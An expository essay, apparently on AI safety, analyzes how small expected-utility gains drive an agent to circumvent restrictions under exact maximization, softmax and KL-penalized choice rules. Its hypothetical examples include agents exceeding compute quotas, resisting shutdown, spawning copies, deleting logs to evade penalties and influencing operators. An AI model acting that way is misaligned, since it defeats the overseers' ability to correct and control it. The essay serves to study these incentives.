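# How small utility gains change choices under exact maximization, softmax and KL-penalized policies

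## The argument about small gains and the three choice rules

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, or does choose, when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. Its standard measure of an action's worth is expected utility: the average of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the definition as

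$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's lights. The theory's rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, or any one of them if several tie. In the encyclopedia's example a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Taking the umbrella comes to 5 and leaving it comes to 4, so the walker takes it. The size of the difference plays no part. A lead of 1 settles the choice, and a lead of one millionth would settle it just as firmly.

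That feature matters for AI safety because designers restrict their systems with measures such as an off switch, a spending limit or a ban on using the internet. A circumventing action is one that gets around such a restriction, and a compliant action is one that respects it. The gain, written $\Delta$, is the expected utility of the circumventing action minus that of the best compliant action. How an agent responds to a given gain depends on its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation.

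Suppose an agent must finish a computing job, and its designers have set a quota of processor time that it is able to exceed. The job succeeds with probability 0.990 if the agent keeps to the quota, and with probability 0.991 if it ignores the quota and uses the extra time to repeat a few doubtful steps. The agent's utility is 1 if the job is finished and 0 if it isn't, with no term for the quota. The expected utility of each action therefore equals its probability of success, and ignoring the quota increases expected utility by $\Delta = 0.001$. Over ten thousand jobs, the agent would finish about ten more by ignoring the quota.

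### The argument in premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularized this reasoning with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published essays on AI alignment, gives the broomstick a seemingly modest goal, with a utility of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. A broomstick that reasons with probabilities never becomes certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory may be faulty. Adding another bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, and so raises the expected utility. In *AI Alignment*, the slides for a 2016 talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky expressed this step as an inequality in which a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected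 utility than a 99.9% chance.

The arithmetic that favors adding a surplus bucket of water, which breaks no rule, also applies to actions that do break rules. In MIRI's transcript of the talk, *AI Alignment*, the broomstick builds more agents so that the cauldron still fills if something happens to the original, which leaves Mickey with no working way to stop it. Yudkowsky stresses that it builds them because they raise the probability of a full cauldron, not because it has a survival instinct. Soares (2017) makes a similar argument in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* about any system whose model of the world is good enough to include the fact that a shutdown would lower its score.

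In general form the argument runs:

1. The agent maximizes exactly: it always takes an action with the highest expected utility.
2. Some circumventing action is available, and the agent's search finds it.
3. By the agent's own estimate, that action has a gain above zero.
4. Therefore the agent takes a circumventing action.

The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about its premises. If premises 2 and 3 hold, every compliant action has an alternative that scores higher, so no compliant action can have the highest score.

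Arguments about coherence support exact maximization. Yudkowsky's example is a person who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will therefore pay for taxi rides in a circle. An agent advanced enough to have eliminated all such losses will behave as if it had a utility function. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines the resulting prediction that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will act as if maximizing expected utility. Soares calls the choice step in real programs "sorta-argmax", because a program rarely has time to evaluate every action and needs only to find one that scores relatively high. Such a program may never examine the circumventing action, but if it does and then takes the best action it examined, a gain of 0.001 still determines its choice.

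Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why blocking one bad action tends to leave a similar one available. In its main example, programmers penalize an AI that pursues human happiness for giving people heroin. The AI switches to cocaine, then to drugs missing from the list, then to paying humans to administer the drugs. The pattern arises only when a search selects actions by their consequences and the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of the blocked action. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition because a designer can check every square. A computing cluster probably does. If the designers block the agent from exceeding its quota, it might borrow another job's allowance and succeed with probability 0.9905, for a gain of 0.0005. One critic replied in the comments that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize something minus a list of exceptions,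 because such a design looks doomed from the start. The article's author traced the disagreement to whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", which is a dispute about premise 1.

Whether the gain is positive depends on what the agent believes about its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that can either act at once, bypassing human oversight, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. If the robot is certain that its plan is worth 1 to the human, and the human presses the switch by mistake one time in a thousand, waiting is worth 0.999 and bypassing is worth 1. Bypassing therefore gains 0.001, the same as in the quota example. If the robot instead thinks the plan might be harmful, and the human always switches it off when it is, waiting becomes strictly better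 and the gain turns negative. (The paper uses $\Delta$ for the incentive to wait, so its sign is reversed.) An exact maximizer can therefore comply, provided it estimates that the gain is negative. In the computing example, a penalty of 0.002 for breaking the quota would also make the gain negative, as long as the penalty also covered the borrowed allowance.

### The non-adversarial principle

The small-gain argument supports the broader view in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which says that designers should build an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. If the AI has an off switch, they should first work out how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. Safeguards remain as fallbacks, like the containment shell that engineers build around a nuclear reactor even though they don't intend it to melt down.

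If an AI searches for ways onto the internet and the plan relies on it finding none, then safety depends on the designers having thought of every class of strategy the search might cover. Soares advises against running code that would try to resist shutdown, even when its programmers are convinced the attempt would fail. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two alternatives: align the AI well enough in a domain that its searches there are harmless, or keep it from searching there at all. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky settles for a practical target, an AI that need not be enthusiastic about its safety measures but leaves them alone and has no incentive to change how they work.

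An exact maximizer has no incentive to circumvent a restriction only if the gain is zero or less for every circumventing action its search can reach, and at zero it is indifferent. Restrictions usually reduce the utility an agent can achieve, as when a quota interferes with a job, so designers should expect small positive gains from circumvention unless they have taken special care. The argument implies that any such gain is enough to make the agent try to circumvent the restriction.

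A softer choice rule would give designers some margin for error here, but it would not fully satisfy the principle, because the agent would still calculate the value of ignoring the quota and would only act on the result less reliably. No one has a finished method for removing the search, either. Arbital calls implementation a major open problem, because a sufficiently capable general search for ways to fetch coffee will include a search for ways to avoid being shut down before the coffee arrives.

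### Three choice rules

From here on, $U(a)$ stands for the expected utility of action $a$. An arg-max policy, which performs exact or hard maximization, satisfies

$$\pi(a) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad U(a) = \max_b U(b).$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$, and $b$ ranges over all available actions. The policy can divide probability in any way among actions tied for the highest utility, but must give every other action probability zero.

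A rule can give up exact maximization without being soft. Arbital describes a satisficer, which accepts any action with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Both quota actions meet that threshold, so the rule permits either and gives no probability for each. Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that a satisficer able to modify itself may also find it acceptable to become a maximizer.

A softmax policy, also known as a Boltzmann policy, does fix the probabilities:

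$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(U(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(U(b)/\tau)}.$$

The exponential function, exp, turns utilities into positive weights, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend on differences in utility divided by the temperature $\tau$. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes that policies of this type stay random at every temperature above zero, and that a temperature of zero brings back ordinary maximization. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same rule to model a fallible human at the off switch, who errs mostly when little is at stake.

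For a softmax policy, the temperature also determines whether a utility gain of 0.001 is small or large. Multiplying every utility by a thousand makes the policy much sharper unless the temperature rises by the same factor. The same change has no effect on an arg-max policy, since the order of the actions stays the same.

The softmax rule is closely connected to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of each action's probability, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. With natural logarithms, a policy that always does the same thing has entropy 0, an even split between two actions has 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced a method for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the agent maximizes reward plus the temperature times the entropy of its policy. For a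 single choice, the softmax policy maximizes this sum.

Developers of language models usually start from a model that already has habits, and they want reward training to improve it without wrecking it. A KL-penalized policy is the solution to

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \Big\}.$$

$R(a)$ is the reward for action $a$, which for a language model may be a whole response. The reference policy $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, usually the model before reward training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls $\beta$ a temperature and notes that developers use the same objective whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness.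 *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the solution as the starting policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. Suppose the starting model ignores the quota 1% of the time. Training that raises the figure to 50% produces a divergence of 1.61, while training that lowers it from 50% to 1% produces only 0.64. The first is larger because the divergence increases sharply when a rare action becomes common.

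We can compare two actions under any of these policies using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Equal probabilities give log-odds of 0, a split of 73 to 27 gives about 1, and a split of 99 to 1 gives about 4.6. Log-odds are a convenient unit for the effect of a small gain because softmax policies convert differences in utility directly into differences in log-odds.

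### Which premise changes

Premises 2 and 3 still hold when either of the softer rules replaces arg-max. The agent can still ignore the quota, and doing so still adds 0.001. Only premise 1 no longer holds, so the argument now gives a probability that the agent will ignore the quota instead of a definite prediction.

That change need not be large. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) tested whether most goals still favor keeping more options open when the agent is not an exact maximizer. It assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to three outcomes in all six possible orders, and compared choosing from a pair of outcomes with choosing the third. An exact maximizer picks from the pair in four of the six orders. In those four orders, a Boltzmann agent at temperature 1 picks from the pair with a probability of at least 0.993, so the conclusion barely changes. But the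 deciding difference in utility is at least five times the temperature in every comparison. In the quota example, at the same temperature, the difference is only a thousandth of the temperature. The increase in how often the agent ignores the quota then depends on the ratio of $\Delta$ to the temperature and, for a KL-penalized policy, on how often the starting model already ignored it.

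## Exact maximization: why any positive difference decides

Take the computing agent again and give it just two actions, keeping to the quota and ignoring it. If $p(\Delta)$ is the probability that an arg-max policy ignores the quota, then

$$p(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \\ \text{anything from 0 to 1} & \text{if } \Delta = 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } \Delta > 0. \end{cases}$$

The function is flat on either side of zero, so raising the gain from 0.001 to 0.5 doesn't change what the agent does. But raising it from −0.000001 to 0.000001 changes the agent from never ignoring the quota to always ignoring it.

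*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) illustrates the jump with an environment whose reward is $cx$. The agent should go right if $c$ is positive and left if it is negative, so a small change in $c$ affects the best direction only when $c$ is near zero. In another example, the agent must outrun a treadmill to reach a room with a reward of 10. If the agent is barely fast enough, a slightly faster treadmill completely changes its best course of action, even though the reward stays the same. Similarly, the gain from ignoring a quota can cross zero when an agent becomes slightly better at getting around the quota.

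### Smooth values and abrupt choices

The mathematician Claude Berge proved the general result in 1959. In its simplest form, Berge's maximum theorem applies when the set of available actions is fixed and compact (a technical condition that every finite set meets) and the utilities vary continuously. The value of the best action then also varies continuously. The guarantee about which action is best is weaker. A tiny change in the utilities can't make a clearly inferior action the best one, but even an arbitrarily small change can make one of several tied actions no longer best.

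In the quota example the best achievable value is $0.990 + \max(0, \Delta)$, which has a kink at zero but no jump:

| Gain Δ | Best achievable value | Probability of ignoring the quota | Cost of making the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.001 |
| −0.000001 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 0.990 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.990001 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 1 | 0.001 |

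When two options are nearly tied, choosing the worse one loses the agent only the small difference in utility between them. An agent that always keeps to the quota can still score within 0.001 of the maximum, so a near-perfect score is no evidence about whether an agent complies. It is also hard to distinguish an agent that always keeps to the quota from one that never does by comparing their success rates, because an engineer would need about 75,000 jobs from each for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

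*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies Berge's theorem to reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards over many steps and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, shrinks the later ones. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the long-run value of each action under optimal play changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose the best action leads the runner-up by 0.001 in long-run value. With this discount factor, any change in the rewards smaller than 0.000005 keeps it the best, because each action's value changes by less than 0.0005. This margin of safety shrinks with the lead and is zero at a tie.

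Xu proves that the choice can jump at a tie by adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the long-run value of one of the tied actions and working backward to a reward function that would produce the new values. That function differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, yet it makes the favored action the only optimal one. Dividing the probability evenly among tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. Half the probability still moves at once when two actions are tied, and nine-tenths moves when ten are tied.

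Exact maximization doesn't always produce a jump, however. If the agent can exceed its quota by any amount $x$, and each further unit of processor time helps less, its net benefit might be $gx - x^2/2$. For positive $g$, the best overrun is then $x = g$, which shrinks smoothly to zero with $g$. A small incentive therefore leads to a small violation, though the agent still commits it with certainty. If the agent can only leave an off switch working or disable it, no such small violation is available.

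### Rescaling and randomizing

Rescaling utilities doesn't change an arg-max policy. Multiplying every utility by a positive number $k$ and adding a constant turns the gain from $\Delta$ into $k\Delta$, which has the same sign. The gain of 0.001 is a thousandth of the difference between a finished job and a failed one, and that ratio stays the same in any units. A designer may care about the ratio, but the arg-max rule depends only on the sign of the gain, so any positive gain decides the choice, however small it is.

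Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied how much an observer can infer about a reward function from behavior. The set of optimal policies stays the same under any change to the rewards that preserves the best actions in every state. A Boltzmann policy stays the same under far fewer changes. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy only if they differ by two specific transformations, both of which preserve the differences in long-run value between the actions available in a state. So an observer who sees an exact maximizer ignore the quota can infer that the gain wasn't negative, but nothing about its size. If the agent were a Boltzmann agent with a known temperature, the observer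 could also infer the size from how often it ignored the quota.

An exact maximizer also has nothing to gain from mixing its actions. If it ignores the quota with probability $p$, its expected utility is

$$(1-p)\,U_{\text{comply}} + p\,(U_{\text{comply}} + \Delta) = U_{\text{comply}} + p\Delta.$$

This is linear in $p$, so for any positive gain the best choice is $p = 1$. Ignoring the quota half the time would yield half the gain. Icard (2019) makes the general argument in *Why Be Random?* that the expected utility of a random mixture is an average over the actions in it, so it can't exceed the utility of the best one. Randomizing therefore lowers expected utility unless the actions in the mixture are tied for best.

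Icard allows for exceptions, such as an opponent who learns the agent's strategy before moving, or an agent with too little memory to carry out the best plan. In one example, a driver faces 35 stop signs. A patrol officer watches each with probability 0.1 and a ticket costs 20, so driving through a sign costs 2 on average. Stopping wears out the car, and $K$ stops cost $1.1^K$ in total. The best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three signs, because a 33rd stop would add 2.1, more than the average cost of driving through. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow that plan. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 costs this driver 27.4 on average, compared with 28.1 for always stopping. The driver randomizes only because it lowers the average cost, and an exact maximizer would do so for any reduction, however small.

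### The pink car

Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives an AI the task of painting one car pink. Its utility is capped like the broomstick's, at 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the cap does not ensure modest effort because, as with the cauldron, the agent still prefers a plan with a slightly higher probability of success.

Suppose an agent's only goal is that at least one pink car exists, and each round of effort, such as another coat of paint or a spare car, cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was. After $n$ rounds the expected utility is $1 - 10^{-n}$, and the next round adds $0.9 \times 10^{-n}$. Starting from 0.999, the gains are 0.0009, 0.00009 and so on. All the later rounds together add at most 0.001, but each gain is positive, so an exact maximizer carries out every round it can. According to Arbital, if for every prospect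 there is a better one that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), the agent has reason to use all the energy in the universe. Turning all reachable matter into pink cars would be optimal if it made the existence of at least one pink car even slightly more probable.

The cap on utility doesn't limit how much effort the agent will use, because the utility function has no penalty for effort. Subtracting 0.00001 for each round would stop the agent at a probability of 0.99999, since another round would gain only 0.000009. Extra effort may also stop helping, for example if it risks damaging the car. Numerical precision sets another limit, because a program that stores the probability as an ordinary 64-bit number can't distinguish $1 - 10^{-17}$ from $1 - 10^{-18}$, although it could if it stored the chance of failure instead. The conclusion about the universe's energy therefore depends on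 effort carrying no penalty and always helping, as well as on exact maximization.

Arbital argues against relying on a penalty term because an exact maximizer would optimize that term just as hard. An AI penalized for side effects would try to minimize its measured impact to the twentieth decimal place, and a search that intense is likely to find any subtle flaw in the measure. Arbital favors an AI that stops searching once the impact is fairly low. One candidate is the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the possible outcomes instead of seeking the best one.

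### Deterrence by a small penalty

A small change in utility can flip an exact maximizer's choice in either direction, so designers can answer the small-gain argument with a small penalty. If a gain of 0.001 makes the agent ignore its quota every time, a penalty of 0.0011 makes it comply every time. Xu proves the corresponding result for rewards, that when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small adjustment can make whichever one the designers prefer strictly better. If the penalty covered every violation, an exact maximizer would be safer than a softmax agent, which would still break the rule occasionally.

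For this to work, the penalty has to outweigh the gain wherever the agent might act. If $P$ is the size of the penalty and $q$ the probability, by the agent's estimate, that it will apply, the designers need

$$q_{s,r}\,P > \Delta_{s,r} \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and every route } r.$$

A penalty that works in one situation can fail in another. In Icard's example, the ticket is enough to make a driver stop at a single stop sign, because stopping lowers utility by 1.1 and driving through lowers it by 2 on average. A driver who meets 35 stop signs won't stop at all of them, because the utility lost by one more stop eventually exceeds the expected loss from a ticket.

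A large enough penalty can deal with the size of a gain, at least when utility has a cap. A job is worth at most 1 to the computing agent, so no gain can exceed 1. A penalty slightly above 1 would outweigh the gain in every situation if it always applied, and a penalty slightly above 100 would be enough if the designers caught at least one violation in a hundred.

Making a penalty cover every unwanted behavior is harder than making it large enough. In Arbital's heroin example the penalty is 100, and raising it to 1,000 wouldn't stop the AI from switching to cocaine, because the penalty doesn't apply to cocaine. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that there is reason to expect the substitute to resemble the banned behavior, because the banned behavior probably scored highly. An agent can also avoid a penalty by hiding what it did. If the penalty depends on a log of processor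 use, an agent that can delete the log entry keeps nearly all of its gain, and a bigger penalty only makes deletion more valuable.

Off switches raise the same difficulty. Arbital considers adding a clause to the utility function that rewards the existence of a shutdown button. The AI then has a reason to keep the button but prevent anyone from pressing it. Another clause might reward the AI for having the button pressed whenever its operators want that, which would give it a reason to influence what they want. After each fix, the AI can still gain utility in some other unintended way. Instead of adding more and more penalties, Arbital suggests limiting the AI to categories of strategy that people have actively approved, which rules out unforeseen strategies by default.

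A very large penalty also brings back the pink-car problem. Suppose the computing agent has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally exceeding its quota, with a penalty of 100. Reducing that chance to one in ten million raises expected utility by 0.00009, so an exact maximizer will put any amount of effort into checking its processor use if the effort itself doesn't lower utility.

These objections are about whether designers can meet the condition in practice, which depends on the domain. If they can list every route and the penalty reliably applies to each, deterrence works completely. The less complete their list, the more likely some route still has a positive gain.

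### From optimal policies to trained systems

The jump in choice, the irrelevance of scale and the lack of any benefit from randomizing all follow from the definition of an arg-max policy. Whether real systems maximize exactly is a separate, empirical question, and they may or may not come closer to doing so as they become more capable.

Xu applies the mathematics to language models, which choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a finite vocabulary. When the reward depends only on a correct final answer, many different responses tie for best. A small bonus for a particular format, or a small penalty for length, breaks the tie. Xu offers this as an explanation of why a model's style can change abruptly after a minor adjustment to its reward.

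The explanation is plausible, but the theorem concerns the optimal policy for each reward function, and training may stop well short of that policy. Two reward functions that differ by a millionth can have entirely different optimal policies and still produce almost identical updates over a short training run. Developers also commonly add a KL penalty, which changes the objective. Xu proves that an entropy bonus makes the optimal policy vary continuously with the reward, though it also makes behavior more random. An abrupt change in a trained model is therefore weak evidence of exact maximization unless the researchers also know the training objective and how close training came to the optimum.

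## Softmax policies: how far a small advantage moves the odds

An entropy bonus removes the jump in an exact maximizer's choices because it makes certainty costly. Let $p$ again be the probability that the computing agent ignores the quota, and suppose that the agent now maximizes expected utility plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its choice. Leaving out the utility of keeping to the quota, which is the same for every $p$, the quantity to maximize is

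$$p\,\Delta + \tau\big[-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)\big].$$

The expression in brackets forms a dome, highest at an even split and infinitely steep at both ends. However large the gain, an agent that always ignores the quota would therefore score higher on this measure if it complied very occasionally. The best $p$ is where the derivative, $\Delta-\tau\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equals zero, so

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\Delta}{\tau}.$$

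The left side is the log-odds of ignoring the quota. A gain of one temperature unit adds 1 to the log-odds, wherever they started.

With more than two actions, the derivation needs a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, an extra unknown that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. For each action $a$ the condition for a maximum is

$$U(a)-\tau\,(\log\pi(a)+1)-\mu=0,$$

so $\log\pi(a)$ equals $U(a)/\tau$ plus a constant that all the actions share. Taking exponentials gives the softmax rule. Entropy curves downward everywhere, so no other policy does as well. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) sets out this proof for players in a game. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same result to a language model's choice of its next token, with the model's scores in place of utilities. Ortega and Braun, in *An axiomatic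 formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), call the sum of expected utility and uncertainty "free utility" and use it to describe agents with limited rationality.

Softmax can also be derived without starting from entropy. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) starts from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the ratio between two actions' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. The paper also requires this ratio, $\psi(d)$, to depend only on the difference $d$ between the two utilities and to increase with it. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the third equals the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third, so $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2)$. The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, so softmax is the only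 choice rule that meets these conditions. Economists get the same formula by adding a certain kind of random noise to each utility. IIA causes problems when an agent has several ways to do the same thing.

### The slope and the running example

Solving for the probability gives $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau})$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{d\Delta}=\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau}\le\frac{1}{4\tau}.$$

The slope is greatest at an even split, where $p(1-p)$ is one quarter. For a gain of 0.001 from ignoring the quota, the probabilities are:

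| Temperature τ | Δ/τ | Odds of ignoring the quota | Probability of ignoring the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.25% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.11 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the gain raises the probability of choosing the better option from 50% to 50.25%. At 0.0001, the agent is in practice an exact maximizer. Its probability of choosing an option still varies smoothly with the gain, but the slope can reach 2,500, so the probability goes from almost zero to almost one within about a thousandth of a unit of utility on either side of zero. Designers can therefore rely on softmax to limit the effect of a gain only if the gain is small compared with the temperature.

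When there are several actions, raising the utility of one lowers the probability of all the others. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that, at a temperature of 1, the probability $p$ of that action rises at the rate $p(1-p)$, while the probability $q$ of each other action falls at the rate $pq$. That review and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) both prove a limit of one half on the overall rate of change. At temperature $\tau$, changing each utility by at most $\varepsilon$ therefore changes each action's probability by at most $\varepsilon/(2\tau)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the limit is half a percentage point.

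Randomness alone doesn't produce this smoothness. The ε-greedy rule, common in reinforcement learning, usually takes the best action and otherwise picks one at random. If the computing agent picks at random on 10% of jobs, it ignores the quota 5% of the time when the gain is slightly negative and 95% of the time when it is slightly positive. This jump is slightly smaller than an exact maximizer's but just as abrupt.

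### Strong preferences and low temperatures look alike

The gain and the temperature enter the formula only as a ratio. An agent that ignores its quota 73.1% of the time may have a gain of 0.001 and a temperature of 0.001, or a gain of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1. An observer can't tell which from that choice alone, however often the agent makes it. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is meaningless until someone sets the scale of the rewards.

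The scale can be fixed by convention. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, assigns 1 to the best consequence and 0 to the worst, as the quota example does with finished and failed jobs. An observer who knows the expected utilities on that scale can recover the temperature from choices, as long as the options differ in value. For the computing agent, the observer could collect jobs on which the extra processor time raises the chance of success by different known amounts, and plot the log-odds of ignoring the quota against those amounts. The points should fall on a straight line with slope $1/\tau$. If the line does not pass through the origin, the agent has some preference about the quota itself that the convention left out.

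The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the same choice, but it matters once designers change the incentives. An agent with a gain of 0.001 from breaking the quota and a temperature of 0.001 breaks it as often as an agent with a gain of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1. If designers add a penalty of 0.002 for breaking the quota, the first agent loses 0.001 by breaking it and does so only 26.9% of the time. The second still gains 0.098 and breaks it 72.7% of the time.

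Helzner also fitted the model to choices by two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and urn gambles, while varying the sampling temperature. The data supported an effect of sampling temperature on sensitivity to expected utility in two of the four combinations of language model and task, and were inconclusive in the other two. The fitted temperature describes how a system responds to differences in value, and it need not equal the sampling temperature.

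### When the gain is large

Softmax gives little protection against a harmful action when the AI expects a large gain from it. Jacob Cannell argued on the web forum LessWrong that useful AI planners will choose by something like softmax, so alignment arguments that assume arg-max rest on a false premise. The cryptographer Wei Dai asked which arguments fail once softmax replaces arg-max. In Dai's example, an AI with a flawed utility function becomes superintelligent and is ordered to shut down. It estimates that staying on is vastly better than shutting down, so a softmax policy stays on with probability near 1.

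The quota example gives the same result. If shutting down leaves a job unfinished, it has a utility of 0, while carrying on has a utility of 0.990. At a temperature of 0.1, the log-odds are 9.9 and the agent resists shutdown 99.995% of the time if it is able to, even though it is close to indifferent about the quota at that temperature. A utility gain of 4.6 times the temperature makes resistance 99% likely, and each further gain of 2.3 times the temperature cuts the remaining chance of compliance to about a tenth.

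Cannell, who was disputing the claim that arg-max magnifies any slight imperfection in a utility function into disaster, replied that the example assumes failure from the start. This reply doesn't refute Dai's arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't cover slight imperfections that produce only slight gains. They disagree mainly about whether a flawed objective tends to produce gains that are large compared with the temperature, and that doesn't depend on the choice rule.

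### Many routes around one restriction

So far the agent has had one way to comply and one way to circumvent. Give it $n$ circumventing actions, each with gain $\Delta$, and the log-odds of circumvention become

$$\frac{\Delta}{\tau}+\log n.$$

With nine routes and no gain, the agent circumvents the restriction 90% of the time. Having $n$ routes has the same effect as adding a bonus of $\tau\log n$ to the utility of a single route. For nine routes at a temperature of 0.1, that bonus is 0.22, or 220 times the gain in the quota example. A penalty of 0.2 on every route would only reduce circumvention to 55%.

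Economists know this as the red-bus/blue-bus problem, which *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making* (2021) traces to work by Gérard Debreu in 1960 and Daniel McFadden in 1974. A traveler is indifferent between a car and a blue bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its color. A real traveler would presumably still drive half the time. Under IIA, however, the car and the blue bus must remain equally likely. The red bus is as good as the blue one, so each option gets a third of the trips, and the traveler takes a bus two times out of three.

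The same problem arises in language models whenever two responses mean the same thing. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favorite pet. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets a probability of one half. Adding "feline" reduces "dog" to one third, although preferences between the animals haven't changed. Pitis considers eleven responses of equal value, ten of which paraphrase one another. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the other response 9%.

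The effect depends on how finely the actions are divided. Exceeding a quota by one, two or three seconds could be listed as three routes or as one. Duplicates can also help designers, since the softmax rule itself favors neither compliance nor circumvention. With nine ways to comply and one to circumvent, all equally good, the probability of circumvention would fall to 10%.

Blocking individual routes therefore works slowly. Blocking one of the nine lowers circumvention from 90% to 88.9%, and blocking eight lowers it only to 50%. This is still somewhat better than an exact maximizer with a positive gain, which would circumvent every time until designers blocked the last route.

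One possible remedy is to group similar actions, though someone still has to work out which actions belong together. In the nested logit model, which Pitis recommends for such cases, the agent chooses between groups and then within the chosen group. If the nine equally good routes form one group, the odds of circumvention become $9^k$ to 1, where $k$ ranges from 0 (the routes count as one action) to 1 (they count as nine). The probability of circumvention is 50% at $k=0$, 75% at $k=0.5$ and 90% at $k=1$.

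In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) have the agent learn which actions to group together. They train a model to infer which action the agent took from the situations before and after it. Actions that could have produced the same change are redundant, and the method rewards variety in where the agent ends up rather than in its actions. One test is a four-room maze where the goal is up and to the left of the start, but the list of actions contains several copies of "right". The method was designed to improve exploration, but it would also stop nine routes to one result from counting as nine separate options. It would not help where the routes lead to different results, as they would if the agent could exceed its own quota or borrow another job's.

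### One act that unlocks many gains

Small gains can also accumulate over a long plan. Suppose the computing agent has 1,000 jobs and a temperature of 0.1, and decides separately whether to ignore the quota on each job. On average, it ignores the quota on 50.25% of them, or about 502 jobs, compared with 500 for an agent with no gain from doing so.

Now suppose the agent first decides whether to edit a configuration file so that every later job gets the extra processor time automatically. That single edit secures all 1,000 gains, so its gain is 1 and its log-odds are 10, and the agent makes it 99.995% of the time. The temperature and the advantage on each job are unchanged, but softmax responds to the total gain from a decision. Disabling an off switch or obtaining an administrator's password could have the same structure, because either may be useful repeatedly later.

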